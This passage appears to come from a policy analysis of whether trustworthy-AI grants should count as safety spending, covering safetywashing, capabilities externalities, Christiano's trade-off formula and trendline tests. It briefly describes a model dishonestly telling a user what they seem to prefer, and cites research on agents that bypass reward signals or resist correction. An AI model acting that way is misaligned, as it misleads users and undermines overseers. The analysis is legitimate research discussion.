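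Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model carries 10 units of risk from its own mistakes and 10 from misuse. A more capable successor makes fewer mistakes, so the first figure falls to 6, but it is more useful to criminals, so the second rises to 16. Total risk rises from 20 to 22, but someone who looked only at a benchmark of mistakes would report a large improvement in safety.

It is hard to say how often this happens. The 2024 paper's evidence for growing misuse risk is a quiz on hazardous knowledge, and a model that answers more of the questions correctly won't necessarily cause more harm. Nobody in this debate has measured the two kinds of risk on a common scale, so whether total risk rises or falls is a matter of judgement.

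The second argument applies to research that makes models more capable, whereas the first applies to properties that improve as models become more capable. A project that adjusts the confidence levels of finished models without changing their answers might be working on a property that was going to improve anyway, but it adds nothing to the risk of misuse. A project that trains a better general-purpose network and reports better calibration as one of the benefits could have both problems. If the harm from added capability were large enough, the second argument would justify counting a grant as negative safety spending instead of just discounting it.

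Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety research aim to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who did early work on training models with human feedback, thinks this would sacrifice useful safety work for very small delays in AI progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that some long-term safety problems can only be studied in more capable models. They answer that there are plenty of neglected and tractable problems to work on now, and that safety researchers can leave capabilities to others and use the results later. By that standard, NSF's plan to have the Rochester project release general-purpose image networks would count against the grant when it is judged as safety research, however useful the networks are.

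### Labels and incentives

The third argument is that labeling a project "safety" is weak evidence of what it does, because people gain from using the label. Ren and colleagues point out that in ordinary computing, gains in speed are fairly easy to tell from gains in security. If the two were as entangled as safety and capability are in AI, people might pass off faster programs as security research.

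They describe three sources of safetywashing, including association and public relations. People tend to treat work from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher as safety research by default, even if the same work under other names would look like an ordinary capabilities paper. Companies also report safety metrics that correlate with capability to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are paying attention.

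The third source, grant applications, matters most for public spending. Researchers have a reason to describe their work in terms of safety if that appeals to grantmakers, even when the advance is mainly in capabilities. A researcher who wants to build a more accurate medical model can truthfully write that wrong diagnoses hurt patients and that the project will reduce them. The reviewers see a real safety problem and a plausible way to reduce it, but they can't tell from the proposal how many of those wrong diagnoses the next generation of models would have eliminated anyway. The funder then reports the grant as safety spending, and later applicants learn to describe their work the same way.

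In his talk, Hendrycks said that accuracy is already the main goal of machine learning, but that people could "rebrand a lot of research as being safety relevant" by calling accuracy truthfulness. He had just helped to set up a public programme for AI safety research. The day before the talk, after a year of negotiation and with help from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, NSF had announced $20 million for it. This was apparently the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, whose call for proposals asked for more than better accuracy. Such a condition gives reviewers grounds to reject a relabelled project, but applicants can also tailor their proposals to it.

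Ren and colleagues give no examples of misleading grant applications and no estimate of how common they are. Their account of the incentive is believable, but it doesn't show that people act on it. They offer somewhat better evidence that the meanings of labels are drifting within research itself. They say researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean feedback on the individual steps of a model's reasoning, or better performance in mathematics, rather than supervision. They call this a jangle fallacy, the mistake of believing that two things differ because they have different names.

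adamk and colleagues worry that without clear standards, priorities will depend on accidents such as what a popular person supports or what some grantmaker is "excited about".

A discount would do little to change the applicants' incentive, because they want the money however an analyst later classifies it. The discount would affect funders more, since they could no longer meet a target for safety spending as easily by relabelling grants they already make.

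### Splitting truthfulness

Hendrycks and Mazeika count only part of truthfulness as a safety goal. They divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is accurate if its answers are correct, calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if it asserts what it believes.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. If it answers Canberra, it is accurate. If it internally represents the capital as Sydney and answers Sydney, it is honest but wrong. If it represents the capital as Canberra but answers Sydney because the user seems to prefer that, it is dishonest, and training it on more geography won't help. A single answer can't show whether the model is calibrated.

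Hendrycks and Mazeika count only calibration and honesty as clear safety goals. They use "advancing general capabilities" to mean raising accuracy on standard tasks, which most of the field is already working on. A model can become better calibrated or more honest without gaining new abilities, so progress on either is less likely to be a by-product of scale or to make misuse easier. Hendrycks has also warned that a model built to seek the truth as well as possible would be a general research tool, which developers would probably use to advance capabilities.

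Hendrycks and Mazeika, who developed the case against capability-linked research, regard calibration as safety, which makes it awkward to use their case to discount calibration grants. Their 2024 data mostly support them. Among chat models, the correlation between calibration and accuracy was only 20.1 percent on one error measure, although it was 95.5 percent on the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy. An analyst who followed Hendrycks and Mazeika would count the calibration work in NSF's San Diego grant in full, rather than at half, and would be more sceptical of any work in the grant that only made the model's answers more accurate.

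Honesty research is harder to fund on this basis because honesty is harder to measure. Researchers have to find out what a model believes before they can tell whether it is saying what it believes. In early 2023, Hendrycks estimated that perhaps ten papers existed on the subject. adamk and colleagues recommend building benchmarks that measure honesty or calibration separately, which would also make it easier to tell what a grant for truthfulness research had achieved.

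### What counts as safety can change

Hendrycks doesn't think any research topic belongs to safety permanently. In an exchange with Christiano, he wrote that empirical results should inform what counts as safety, because deep learning so often surprises people.

His example was adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate attacks. He treated accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the main measure of general capability in computer vision. Making image models more robust to attack tended to lower that accuracy, so he was comfortable calling the work safety research. But he wrote that if adversarial robustness ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capabilities researchers would take it up in large numbers, and safety researchers should then work on other things.

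This condition is much stricter than requiring a high correlation. Robustness research could raise accuracy a little, or robustness and accuracy could rise together across models, without robustness research becoming the best way to improve accuracy. Hendrycks's reason for moving on is also partly that safety researchers would add little by staying once capabilities researchers are doing the work.

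On this view, an analyst totaling safety spending would have to date each grant's classification, because the same project could count as safety spending in 2023 but not in 2028 if the rest of the field had changed. The analyst would also have to decide whether to judge old grants by what funders knew when they awarded them or by what happened later. Judging by later results would change the published totals for past years, and a funder could turn out to have missed a target it had reported meeting.

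### From advice on research to a discount

None of these researchers proposes the fourth step, at least in these works. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety evaluations report their capabilities correlation, that designers look for benchmarks less correlated with capability, and that model developers not claim better safety unless they have made differential progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how a method affects both safety and general capabilities. Neither set of recommendations covers how to add up a government's spending.

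The case includes advice on where to put additional resources. Ren and colleagues note that popular benchmarks influence where funding goes, and adamk, replying to a comment, says funders are among those who should ask which safety problems will persist with scale. adamk and colleagues also discuss a future in which AI systems do much of the research on AI and safety researchers get only a small amount of computing power. They don't want that computing power used for goals that amount to maximising intelligence.

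Discounting such research assumes that a spending total should measure how much extra safety the money bought. An analyst might instead want the total to show how much effort a government is making. A total for cancer research normally includes failed trials, and nobody considers that dishonest. If the total measures effort, a calibration grant could count in full even if larger models later made the research redundant.

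The size of the discount is a further problem. None of the sources suggests subtracting the capabilities correlation, and doing so would be a mistake, because a rank correlation doesn't give the share of an improvement that capability would have produced anyway. The kind of truthfulness TruthfulQA measures has a correlation of about 81 percent, for example, but that doesn't mean a grant for it would keep only 19 percent of its value.

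A discount based on correlation would have to apply beyond trustworthy-AI research. Ren and colleagues found that general capabilities correlate highly with scores on benchmarks of alignment with human preferences, which many AI companies treat as a safety priority, and of scalable oversight, which researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic pursue as safety work. The discount would lower the value of grants in both areas but have little effect on grants for reducing bias.

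## The case against discounting

A discount based on correlation with capability would apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He also argued with Hendrycks, in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, about whether safety researchers should avoid work that makes AI more capable. Anyone who wants to mark a grant down for its capabilities externalities has to estimate how much harm they do, and Christiano suggested a way to think about that, although neither he nor Hendrycks was discussing budgets.

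### Pricing the side effects

Christiano would judge safety research by roughly this formula:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of capabilities

X is the amount of safety progress one would give up to avoid one unit of acceleration. He defines the units so that a unit of safety and a unit of capability take similar labour to discover. For example, he prefers a project that yields ten units of safety and one of capability to a project that yields one unit of safety and no capability.

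If a unit of capability brings a unit of acceleration, the mixed project is worth 10 − X and the pure one is worth 1. The two are equal when X = 9.

| X | Value of the mixed project (10 safety, 1 capability) | Value of the pure project (1 safety, 0 capability) | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | Mixed |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | Mixed |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | Mixed |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Pure |
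| 12 | −2 | 1 | Pure |

When X is between 9 and 10, the mixed project still does some good, but less than the pure one. When X is above 10, the mixed project does net harm, and an analyst using the formula would have to count it as negative safety spending.

The formula doesn't include the correlation with capabilities. A method that recalibrates a finished model without changing its answers has a capability term of zero, so it keeps its full value whatever X is, even if larger models are also better calibrated.

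Christiano estimates that the acceleration is small, though he gives no figure for X. If a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. He guesses that even an extra 10 percent of people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3 percent, because researchers crowd each other out and much of the progress depends on computing power. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed anything up, so they should add less. Over ten years, a 1 percent speedup from the whole safety field comes to about five weeks, so the share of a single university grant would be too small to notice.

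He calls this a rough a priori argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn. He guesses that his own work at OpenAI sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Hendrycks disagrees about at least one case, since he thinks an alignment team's work on InstructGPT made ChatGPT arrive much earlier.

Another commenter objected that safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas, so a head count understates their influence. Christiano replied that where people concerned with safety did speed up AI, they did so mostly through OpenAI's training of GPT-3, which they intended as a big capabilities advance and which was not a by-product of safety research. He is more sympathetic to a narrower restriction against building bigger models sooner to study their safety problems, because the capability gain is deliberate in that case and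 most of the research could wait. By that standard, the San Diego team's add-on modules for checking a model's statements seem harmless, but the general-purpose image networks planned at Rochester deserve more scrutiny.

### Useful products and general capabilities

Christiano also argues that useful safety research almost inevitably makes AI more valuable. Unreliability keeps companies from using machine learning in many applications, so any robustness work that succeeds in practice will make products more valuable. He makes a similar argument about honesty research, because confident falsehoods are a major obstacle to deployment. A funder who rejected everything with commercial side effects would be left mostly with robustness research that doesn't work or addresses problems that haven't arisen yet.

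Hendrycks answers that commercial value differs from general capability. By general capabilities he means broadly useful abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficiency. Companies are more likely to deploy a system they regard as safe. He accepts that this could hasten dangerous AI, but he considers the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He says he can't name a case in which interpretability research made a leading model more accurate.

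This distinction works well for a tool that detects poisoned training data, which makes a product safer to sell without making the model smarter. It works less well for chatbots, because Hendrycks's list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and following clear instructions, which are much of what customers pay for.

### Whether to follow a rule or a formula

Hendrycks accepts that the goal is to improve safety relative to capabilities, but he doubts that people should make decisions by estimating that ratio for each project. Researchers face competition, large incentives to build more powerful models, and a temptation to believe whatever justifies the work they already want to do. He would rather they aim for minimal capabilities externalities, and measure whether they succeed, than pursue a capability because they expect it to reduce risk later. He acknowledges that he may be unusually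 risk-averse and that researchers won't always meet this standard.

The formula is easy to abuse. If a researcher claims ten units of safety but the true figure is four, the break-even value of X falls from 9 to 3. Researchers have no agreed way to measure a unit of safety, so a reviewer would struggle to catch the exaggeration. A rise in accuracy on standard tasks is much easier to check.

But a strict rule sacrifices a lot of value if X is small. At X = 1, the mixed project in Christiano's example is worth nine units, and a funder who rejected it for the pure one would lose eight of them. Christiano complains that he hasn't seen reasonable-looking rough calculations that support such an emphasis on externalities. He is right to ask for them, though his own calculation is also incomplete without a value for X.

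Hendrycks's worry about motivated reasoning applies most directly to researchers who assess their own projects. An independent analyst has less reason to inflate the safety figure, but a government that reports progress towards its own spending target has plenty of reason to do so.

*A note about differential technological development* objects that some safety research has to happen in sequence. If the field needs to try something, learn from it and start again three times over, adding researchers can't fit those rounds into a few years. Acceleration then uses up time that more safety work can't replace, and X should rise as the time left gets shorter. How much this matters depends on the size of the acceleration. In the post's toy model, the work takes 25 years, and 1 percent of that is three months.

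*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) warns that, apart from any capability gains, some alignment work could create a false sense of security that leads people to skip precautions they would otherwise take. Christiano and Hendrycks both give this concern little weight. Christiano thinks developers will use RLHF once they run into a problem it can fix, so holding the technique back wouldn't push them to find a deeper solution. Hendrycks says safety engineers in other industries don't withhold safety measures to avoid a false sense of security.

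The overlap between safety and capabilities may even be an advantage. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to make a system safer, so a negative tax is a gain. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes an ideal technique that would remove the risk of catastrophe and improve capabilities so clearly that every developer would have to adopt it to stay competitive. The post gives RLHF as an early, imperfect example. A safety method reduces risk only if developers use it, and a capability gain gives them a reason to, so the gain can raise the safety term in Christiano's formula as well as the cost term.

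None of this answers the claim that the safety progress would have happened anyway. The ten units in Christiano's example should count only progress that wouldn't have happened without the project. If larger models would have supplied nine of them, the project is worth 1 − X, which is less than the pure project is worth for any X above zero. Christiano partly concedes this point for RLHF, which he thinks somebody was bound to develop sooner or later.

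He defends the early work on RLHF as useful. Researchers find it hard to work productively on difficult alignment problems before they have tried the basic solutions, and other proposals he considers promising use the same technical ingredients. Trying RLHF also shows where it fails, which people could otherwise only argue about. On this view, a grant can be worth its full cost for what it lets other researchers do next, even if larger models or companies would eventually have solved the immediate problem. That is plausible for a first attempt at a technique, but less so for a small improvement after dozens of earlier grants.

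Christiano writes that improving RLHF isn't automatically alignment research, and that a project needs an argument that it helps with important failures. Among other work, he favours research on robustness where developers can't train on the situations a system will meet in use, or where even a very small failure rate matters.

### Defining safety research by its aim

The trade-off formula assumes that safety research should be judged by its results. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) classifies it by purpose instead. On the paper's definition, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The harm can be discrimination or a privacy breach as well as a catastrophe. Correlation with general capabilities doesn't affect whether a project qualifies, and a project can belong to several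 fields at once, so work funded by a calibration grant could be both safety and capabilities research.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini know that many safety researchers don't use the term this way. They ask which concept would be best to have, and they say a good one should explain why typical safety research belongs together and help to reduce harm. They compare their definition with two narrower ones.

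One definition limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. It would exclude much ordinary safety research, since researchers run most of their experiments on existing models. It would also separate problems that share a cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. The other definition limits the field to the methods of safety engineering. It would exclude theoretical work on whether AI agents will seek power, as well as proposals to license large models.

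Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety doesn't cover everything in trustworthy AI. Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan, and a researcher develops a way to tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say such work doesn't necessarily aim to reduce harm, because its purpose may be to help the applicant understand or challenge the decision. They also place much work on power, legitimacy and justice outside AI safety. Some of the explainable-AI projects that UKRI hopes to fund could therefore fall outside the definition, regardless of how they correlate with capabilities.

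The definition only determines whether a grant is safety research. An analyst could accept the definition, count the Rochester grant as safety research and still discount the grant because larger models would have brought most of the improvement anyway. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders to prioritize projects by how much they can be expected to reduce harm, and supporters of a discount could say they are estimating exactly that. The argument is therefore much stronger against excluding such grants than against counting them in part.

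It would also produce a large total if an analyst applied it without weighting. A project can belong to more than one field, so grants that focus only partly on preventing harm would tend to count in full, as they do in FAS's highest estimate for NSF.

### What a search by stated purpose turns up

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) review peer-reviewed AI safety research, identifying it by its stated purpose. They searched two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for terms such as "machine learning" combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They narrowed the search with terms for the stages of a system's life, from design to removal, and ended it on 1 November 2023. To find influential papers the databases had missed, they also followed references from 11 well-known papers.

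After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from the references. They screened titles and abstracts, then read the full texts. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't include a clear need for safe AI in their stated motivation, or were too specific to one application to be of general use. That left 383, or about one in seven.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted, mislabelled or unusual data. Recurring problems in this group included poor classification performance and poor generalisation. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that bypass their reward signal or resist correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much wider than existential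 risk and continues older work on the reliability of machines.

The largest group is very close to ordinary work on accuracy. A spending discount for research that tracks capability might therefore apply to much of what academics publish as safety research. But the choice of search terms partly explains this result. One of the three safety terms was "robust", which statisticians and computer scientists use to mean resistant to noisy data, whether or not safety is at stake.

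Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that the sample covers few preprints and no forum discussions, and may miss research from AI companies. It also ends before most current work on language models. They added their own keywords to each paper, which introduces some bias, though they expect it to have minimal effect on their conclusions.

### Whether purpose can stop relabelling

Screening by stated motivation works tolerably well for published papers, since their authors didn't know the papers would be sorted this way. It would work worse for grant applications once funding depended on the stated motivation. Two teams might plan to train the same image model on the same data, one saying that it wants higher accuracy and the other that it wants to stop vehicles from hitting pedestrians. Only the second project would count as safety research, but the first team could make its project count by changing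 one sentence in its application.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the definition of safety as preventing future catastrophes. They point out that two papers could report similar experiments and only one might present them as relevant to future systems, so the safety label would go to people who already share the right outlook. The same objection applies to their own definition, because authors can add or omit a sentence about preventing harm just as easily.

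They could reply that the real aim counts, whatever the application says. That is fair in principle, but an analyst with a few hundred abstracts can't find out what the applicants really want. The research plan is better evidence. The pedestrian team could commit to measuring missed pedestrians at night, and to reporting failure if overall accuracy rose while those misses stayed the same. A team that only wanted a better general model would have less reason to accept that condition. Purpose alone can't stop relabelling, but tying the purpose to a measured harm discourages it.

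A narrow definition of "safety" doesn't prevent misleading claims either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that if the term refers only to future catastrophes, companies could talk about safety constantly while resisting rules on harm from their current products.

### When accuracy prevents injuries

In some uses, better performance directly reduces harm. If a hospital's software misses fewer tumours, fewer patients go untreated, and they benefit equally whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model.

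Under the standard definitions of safety engineering, anything that makes harmful errors rarer lowers risk. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates for that use.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car's software fails to notice one pedestrian in 1,000, and that one in 50 of these failures causes an injury. A million encounters with pedestrians then lead to 1,000 failures and 20 injuries. If a better model halves the failures and nothing else changes, there are 10 injuries. Most engineers would call this a safety gain, even though the better model also scores higher on general tests.

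The same report gives strong reasons not to equate accuracy with safety. It notes that an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, while current practice for safety-critical software allows only failure rates below one in a billion. The second rate is lower by a factor of 50 million, though this only conveys the scale of the gap, because mistakes per image and failures of a whole subsystem aren't directly comparable. According to the report, closing that gap through statistical learning alone is essentially impossible.

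Average accuracy can also rise without making anyone safer. At a webinar about the findings, described in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, said that machine learning researchers generally focus on the average case, while people who build safety-critical systems worry about the worst case. A model could improve its overall score by getting better at telling dog breeds apart, while still missing as many pedestrians as before.

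A more capable model can be harder to certify because it is meant to work in a broader range of conditions. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said that safety engineers restrict where a system operates to reach a certain level of safety, whereas machine learning researchers want models that generalise to every environment. The National Academies report observes that training on huge and varied data gives foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, far more scope than earlier systems. Such training also makes it harder to say in which conditions the models will work.

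The committee's remedies include several things that trustworthy-AI programmes fund. It wants systems that detect unfamiliar situations and report their own uncertainty, with backups that take over when the learned component is probably wrong. Better calibration helps even if accuracy stays the same, because a car can slow down for an uncertain reading only if its software detects the uncertainty. This is a better argument for funding calibration than the general claim that accuracy is safety. It also weakens the case that larger models will make such research unnecessary, at least where people demand extremely low failure rates.

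People who worry mainly about catastrophe from very capable AI object to this argument. Christiano agrees that a smarter system is less likely to crash a car or start a war by misreading a situation, and that to that extent faster progress looks good for safety. But he thinks most of the risks from such errors are non-catastrophic, and he is more concerned about systems that try to cause harm. For those, he says, the question is how safe a system is at a given level of capability, and reaching that level sooner doesn't help. Similarly, in the 2023 interview, Altman expected much of what engineers know about safety to carry over to things like self-driving cars, but thought that artificial general intelligence needed new safety processes because its stakes are higher and less reversible.

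Someone who accepts this reply could still count the pedestrian work as safety spending, on a separate line from research on catastrophic risk. Deciding what else to count is harder. Fewer errors are better in almost any use of AI, so an analyst who counted every gain in accuracy would count most of NSF's $800 million. The engineering definition of risk gives a narrower test, since it requires a particular harm and some idea of how often it happens. A project to detect pedestrians in fog can meet that test. It would be harder to show that the Rochester project does, because its networks are for all kinds of visual tasks and nobody yet knows which of their mistakes could injure someone.

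## The case for judging methods instead of benchmarks

Christiano's question about how safe a system is at a given level of capability suggests a third way to count trustworthy-AI research. An analyst would accept that rising capability brings some safety by itself, then measure how much each project's method improves safety compared with equally capable models that don't use it.

Someone who judges methods instead of benchmarks wouldn't discount every truthfulness grant just because TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability, since that correlation is a property of the benchmark, not of the methods the grants funded.

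### Five models and two methods

Suppose five models have capability 1 to 5 and score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on a safety benchmark. The two orders match exactly, so the capabilities correlation is 100 percent. Each step in capability comes with 10 points of safety, which gives a trend:

expected safety score = 10 + 10 × capability

Method A adds 15 points to every safety score without changing capability. Method B raises a model's capability by one step and its safety score by 10 points.

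| Capability before | Safety before | Capability and safety with method A | Capability and safety with method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 and 35 | 2 and 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 and 45 | 3 and 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 3 and 55 | 4 and 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 4 and 65 | 5 and 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 5 and 75 | 6 and 70 |

The correlation is still 100 percent after either method, so it can't distinguish them. To find the gain at fixed capability, one subtracts the score that the trend predicts for the model's new capability:

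gain at fixed capability = new safety score − (10 + 10 × new capability)

For the middle model, method A gives 55 − 40 = 15 and method B gives 50 − 50 = 0. Method B produced a model with capability 4 and a safety score of 50, the same as one of the original five models. A plain before-and-after comparison would credit method A with 15 points and method B with 10, which greatly overstates method B's effect.

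Many real methods would fall in between. If a method raised the middle model's capability by one step and its safety by 18 points, 10 of those points would come with the extra capability and the method itself would contribute the other 8.

Ren and colleagues care about whether larger models may make a method unnecessary, and an average gain can hide this. Suppose another method adds 25 points to the weakest model, then 20, 15 and 10 to the next three, and 5 to the strongest. Its average gain is 15, the same as method A's, but if the pattern continues, it will do nothing for a model with capability 6. Researchers therefore have to test a method on models of several sizes to see whether the gain shrinks.

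The formula can also show a gain for a method that only makes a model less capable. If a method lowers the strongest model's capability from 5 to 4 and leaves its safety score at 60, the gain at fixed capability is 10, although the model is no safer. Developers would have little reason to use such a method. It is better to report the changes in safety and capability alongside the gain.

### The trendline test

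Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed this kind of test in 2022. Their example of models A, B and C comes with a figure that plots safety against general capabilities. They judge that the safer model B improves the balance between the two, but that model C doesn't, because its capability rose as well.

They apply the idea to anomaly detection, noticing when an input is unlike anything the model has seen so that a person or a backup system can take over. Their second plot compares image models' ImageNet accuracy with how well the same models detect anomalies, measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve).

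A detector gives each image a score for how unusual it looks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Suppose three ordinary images score 1, 2 and 6, and two anomalies score 5 and 9. The detector correctly ranks five of the six pairs of an anomaly and an ordinary image, missing only the 5 and the 6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 83 percent. Random guessing gives 50 percent and perfect detection gives 100.

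In the plot, more accurate models detect anomalies better, so one can improve anomaly detection by improving accuracy. But the trendline is fairly shallow, and even at 100 percent accuracy it reaches an AUROC of only about 88 percent. At that level, given one ordinary and one anomalous image, the detector would still rate the ordinary one as more anomalous about one time in eight. Doing better requires methods that put models above the line, and some in the plot do so without a substantial gain in accuracy. Researchers in this field often look for better ways to detect anomalies with an already trained model, which doesn't change its accuracy.

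The slope and end point of the trend suggest that anomaly detection won't be solved without dedicated research, even if the correlation alone might suggest it will. But the 88 percent is an extrapolation, and the trend may not stay linear that far. ImageNet accuracy is also only one measure of capability, so a model with a perfect score could keep learning about the world from other data and might get better at detecting anomalies as it learns.

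To measure a method's effect on general capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest using ImageNet accuracy or the reward an agent earns in Atari games. The method should improve safety by more than "it would have been improved by default". More cautious researchers can also check that capability has barely changed. The method that gained 18 points would meet the first standard but fail the second. (The paper also has a questionnaire for researchers who want to analyse their own projects.)

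They sometimes call the target a "safety-capabilities ratio", which one shouldn't take literally. In the example of five models, safety divided by capability falls from 20 for the weakest model to 12 for the strongest, although all five lie exactly on the trend. Distance from the trendline is a better measure.

The Rochester grant shows what the test would require in practice. The project studies self-supervised learning, which Hendrycks and Mazeika list among the capability techniques that also improve robustness and monitoring. If the project's networks turn out to be better calibrated than older ones, that could be an ordinary benefit of better training. A convincing comparison would be with equally accurate networks that other researchers had trained without the project's calibration method.

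### Whether researchers will keep to the test

Ren and colleagues don't object to judging methods. In the abstract of the published version, they offer their analysis as a way to examine new safety methods as well as new benchmarks, and they credit several robustness methods with differential safety progress. They also accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

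Ren and colleagues object that judging methods relies on researchers choosing to hold the model constant. They say such norms have been weak because later work can easily ignore them. If a safety measure correlates highly with capability and becomes popular, researchers will be under strong pressure to raise their scores by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design.

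Their main example is corruption robustness, the ability to recognise images in spite of noise, blur, bad weather and the like. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created a test set called ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. They scored models in two ways, both relative to an early network called AlexNet. If E is a model's error rate, f is the model, c is the type of corruption and s is its severity, the corruption error is

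CE = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The relative corruption error first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures how much worse the model gets:

Relative CE = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

Averaging over the 15 types gives the mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE. Both are percentages, and lower is better.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
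|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 looks much more robust than AlexNet on mCE and slightly less robust on relative mCE. The raw error rates explain this. Going by the figures in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), AlexNet's error on corrupted images averages about 79 percent, about 35 points higher than on clean images. ResNet-50's works out to about 61 percent, about 37 points higher than on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that accuracy explained most of the improvement in corruption robustness up to that point.

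DenseNet-121 is a little less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but loses less accuracy on corrupted ones, which is a robustness gain at fixed capability. DenseNet and ResNeXt were general-purpose designs, previously supported mostly by small gains in ordinary accuracy. A test based purely on results would therefore give some safety credit to capabilities research, which an analyst counting safety spending may not want.

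Ren and colleagues are right that researchers came to rely less on the measure that controls for accuracy. By 2021, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* was calling mCE, which doesn't, the "established performance metric" on ImageNet-C. But specialists didn't forget the controlled measure, which *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists with mCE as a basic metric.

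Ren and colleagues cite a poor example of the drift. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on images paired with text. One of the paper's test sets, ImageNet-A, does track capability very closely, with a correlation of 97.9 percent in Ren and colleagues' data. But the paper also reports effective robustness, which counts only the accuracy on unusual images beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. So the researchers had moved to different test sets but were still controlling for capability.

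The norm was also fairly weak from the start. Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves usually put mCE first, and they had a sensible reason to keep mCE because relative mCE can't be used alone. A classifier that guesses at random is wrong almost every time, with or without corruption, so its error doesn't rise and it gets a perfect relative mCE of zero.

Researchers also don't always need a special metric. When Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned ResNet-50 on images with evened-out contrast, its mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7 to 74.5, while its clean error fell only from 23.87 to 23.55 percent. They changed one thing about one network, so extra accuracy can't account for much of the improvement.

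Ren and colleagues acknowledge that holding the model constant is common in out-of-distribution detection, which is close to anomaly detection. Their stronger evidence for erosion is that Google DeepMind misused BBQ's reading-comprehension questions as a safety test. They say there is "little to no reinforcement" of the norms that creators of safety benchmarks set. The objection is convincing for company announcements, where one headline score is good publicity. It matters less to an analyst assessing a grant, who can insist on a controlled comparison if the researchers published the starting model's results to subtract from the final score.

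In the example of five models, the benchmark correlates perfectly with capability. A strict rule of using only uncorrelated benchmarks would therefore discard it, along with the evidence that method A added 15 points.

### Choosing the baseline

The gain at fixed capability depends on how capability is measured. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives an example. Most CLIP models without further training on ImageNet are clearly more robust than conventionally trained models when ImageNet accuracy is the baseline, but none of the models is significantly more robust than the others when the baseline is accuracy on YFCC-15M, a different collection of images. A funder could therefore honestly report either a large gain or no gain, depending on the baseline.

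A trend among past models may also fail to predict the effect of the next change. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet, its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, roughly three years of progress in the field, but its average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. Under the usual trend, it would have risen. They say they can't confidently explain why it didn't.

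A successful method also changes the baseline. If every developer adopted method A, the five models would score 35 to 75, and a later analyst who drew the trend through those scores would find that method A added nothing. To credit the grant that produced method A, the analyst needs a trend from before developers adopted it. That trend is hard to reconstruct when developers publish only their finished models.

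Some properties that public programmes fund, such as transparency, have no well-established benchmark to draw a trend from, so an analyst would struggle to calculate how much explainable-AI projects improve transparency at a fixed level of capability.

### Research that produces no improved model

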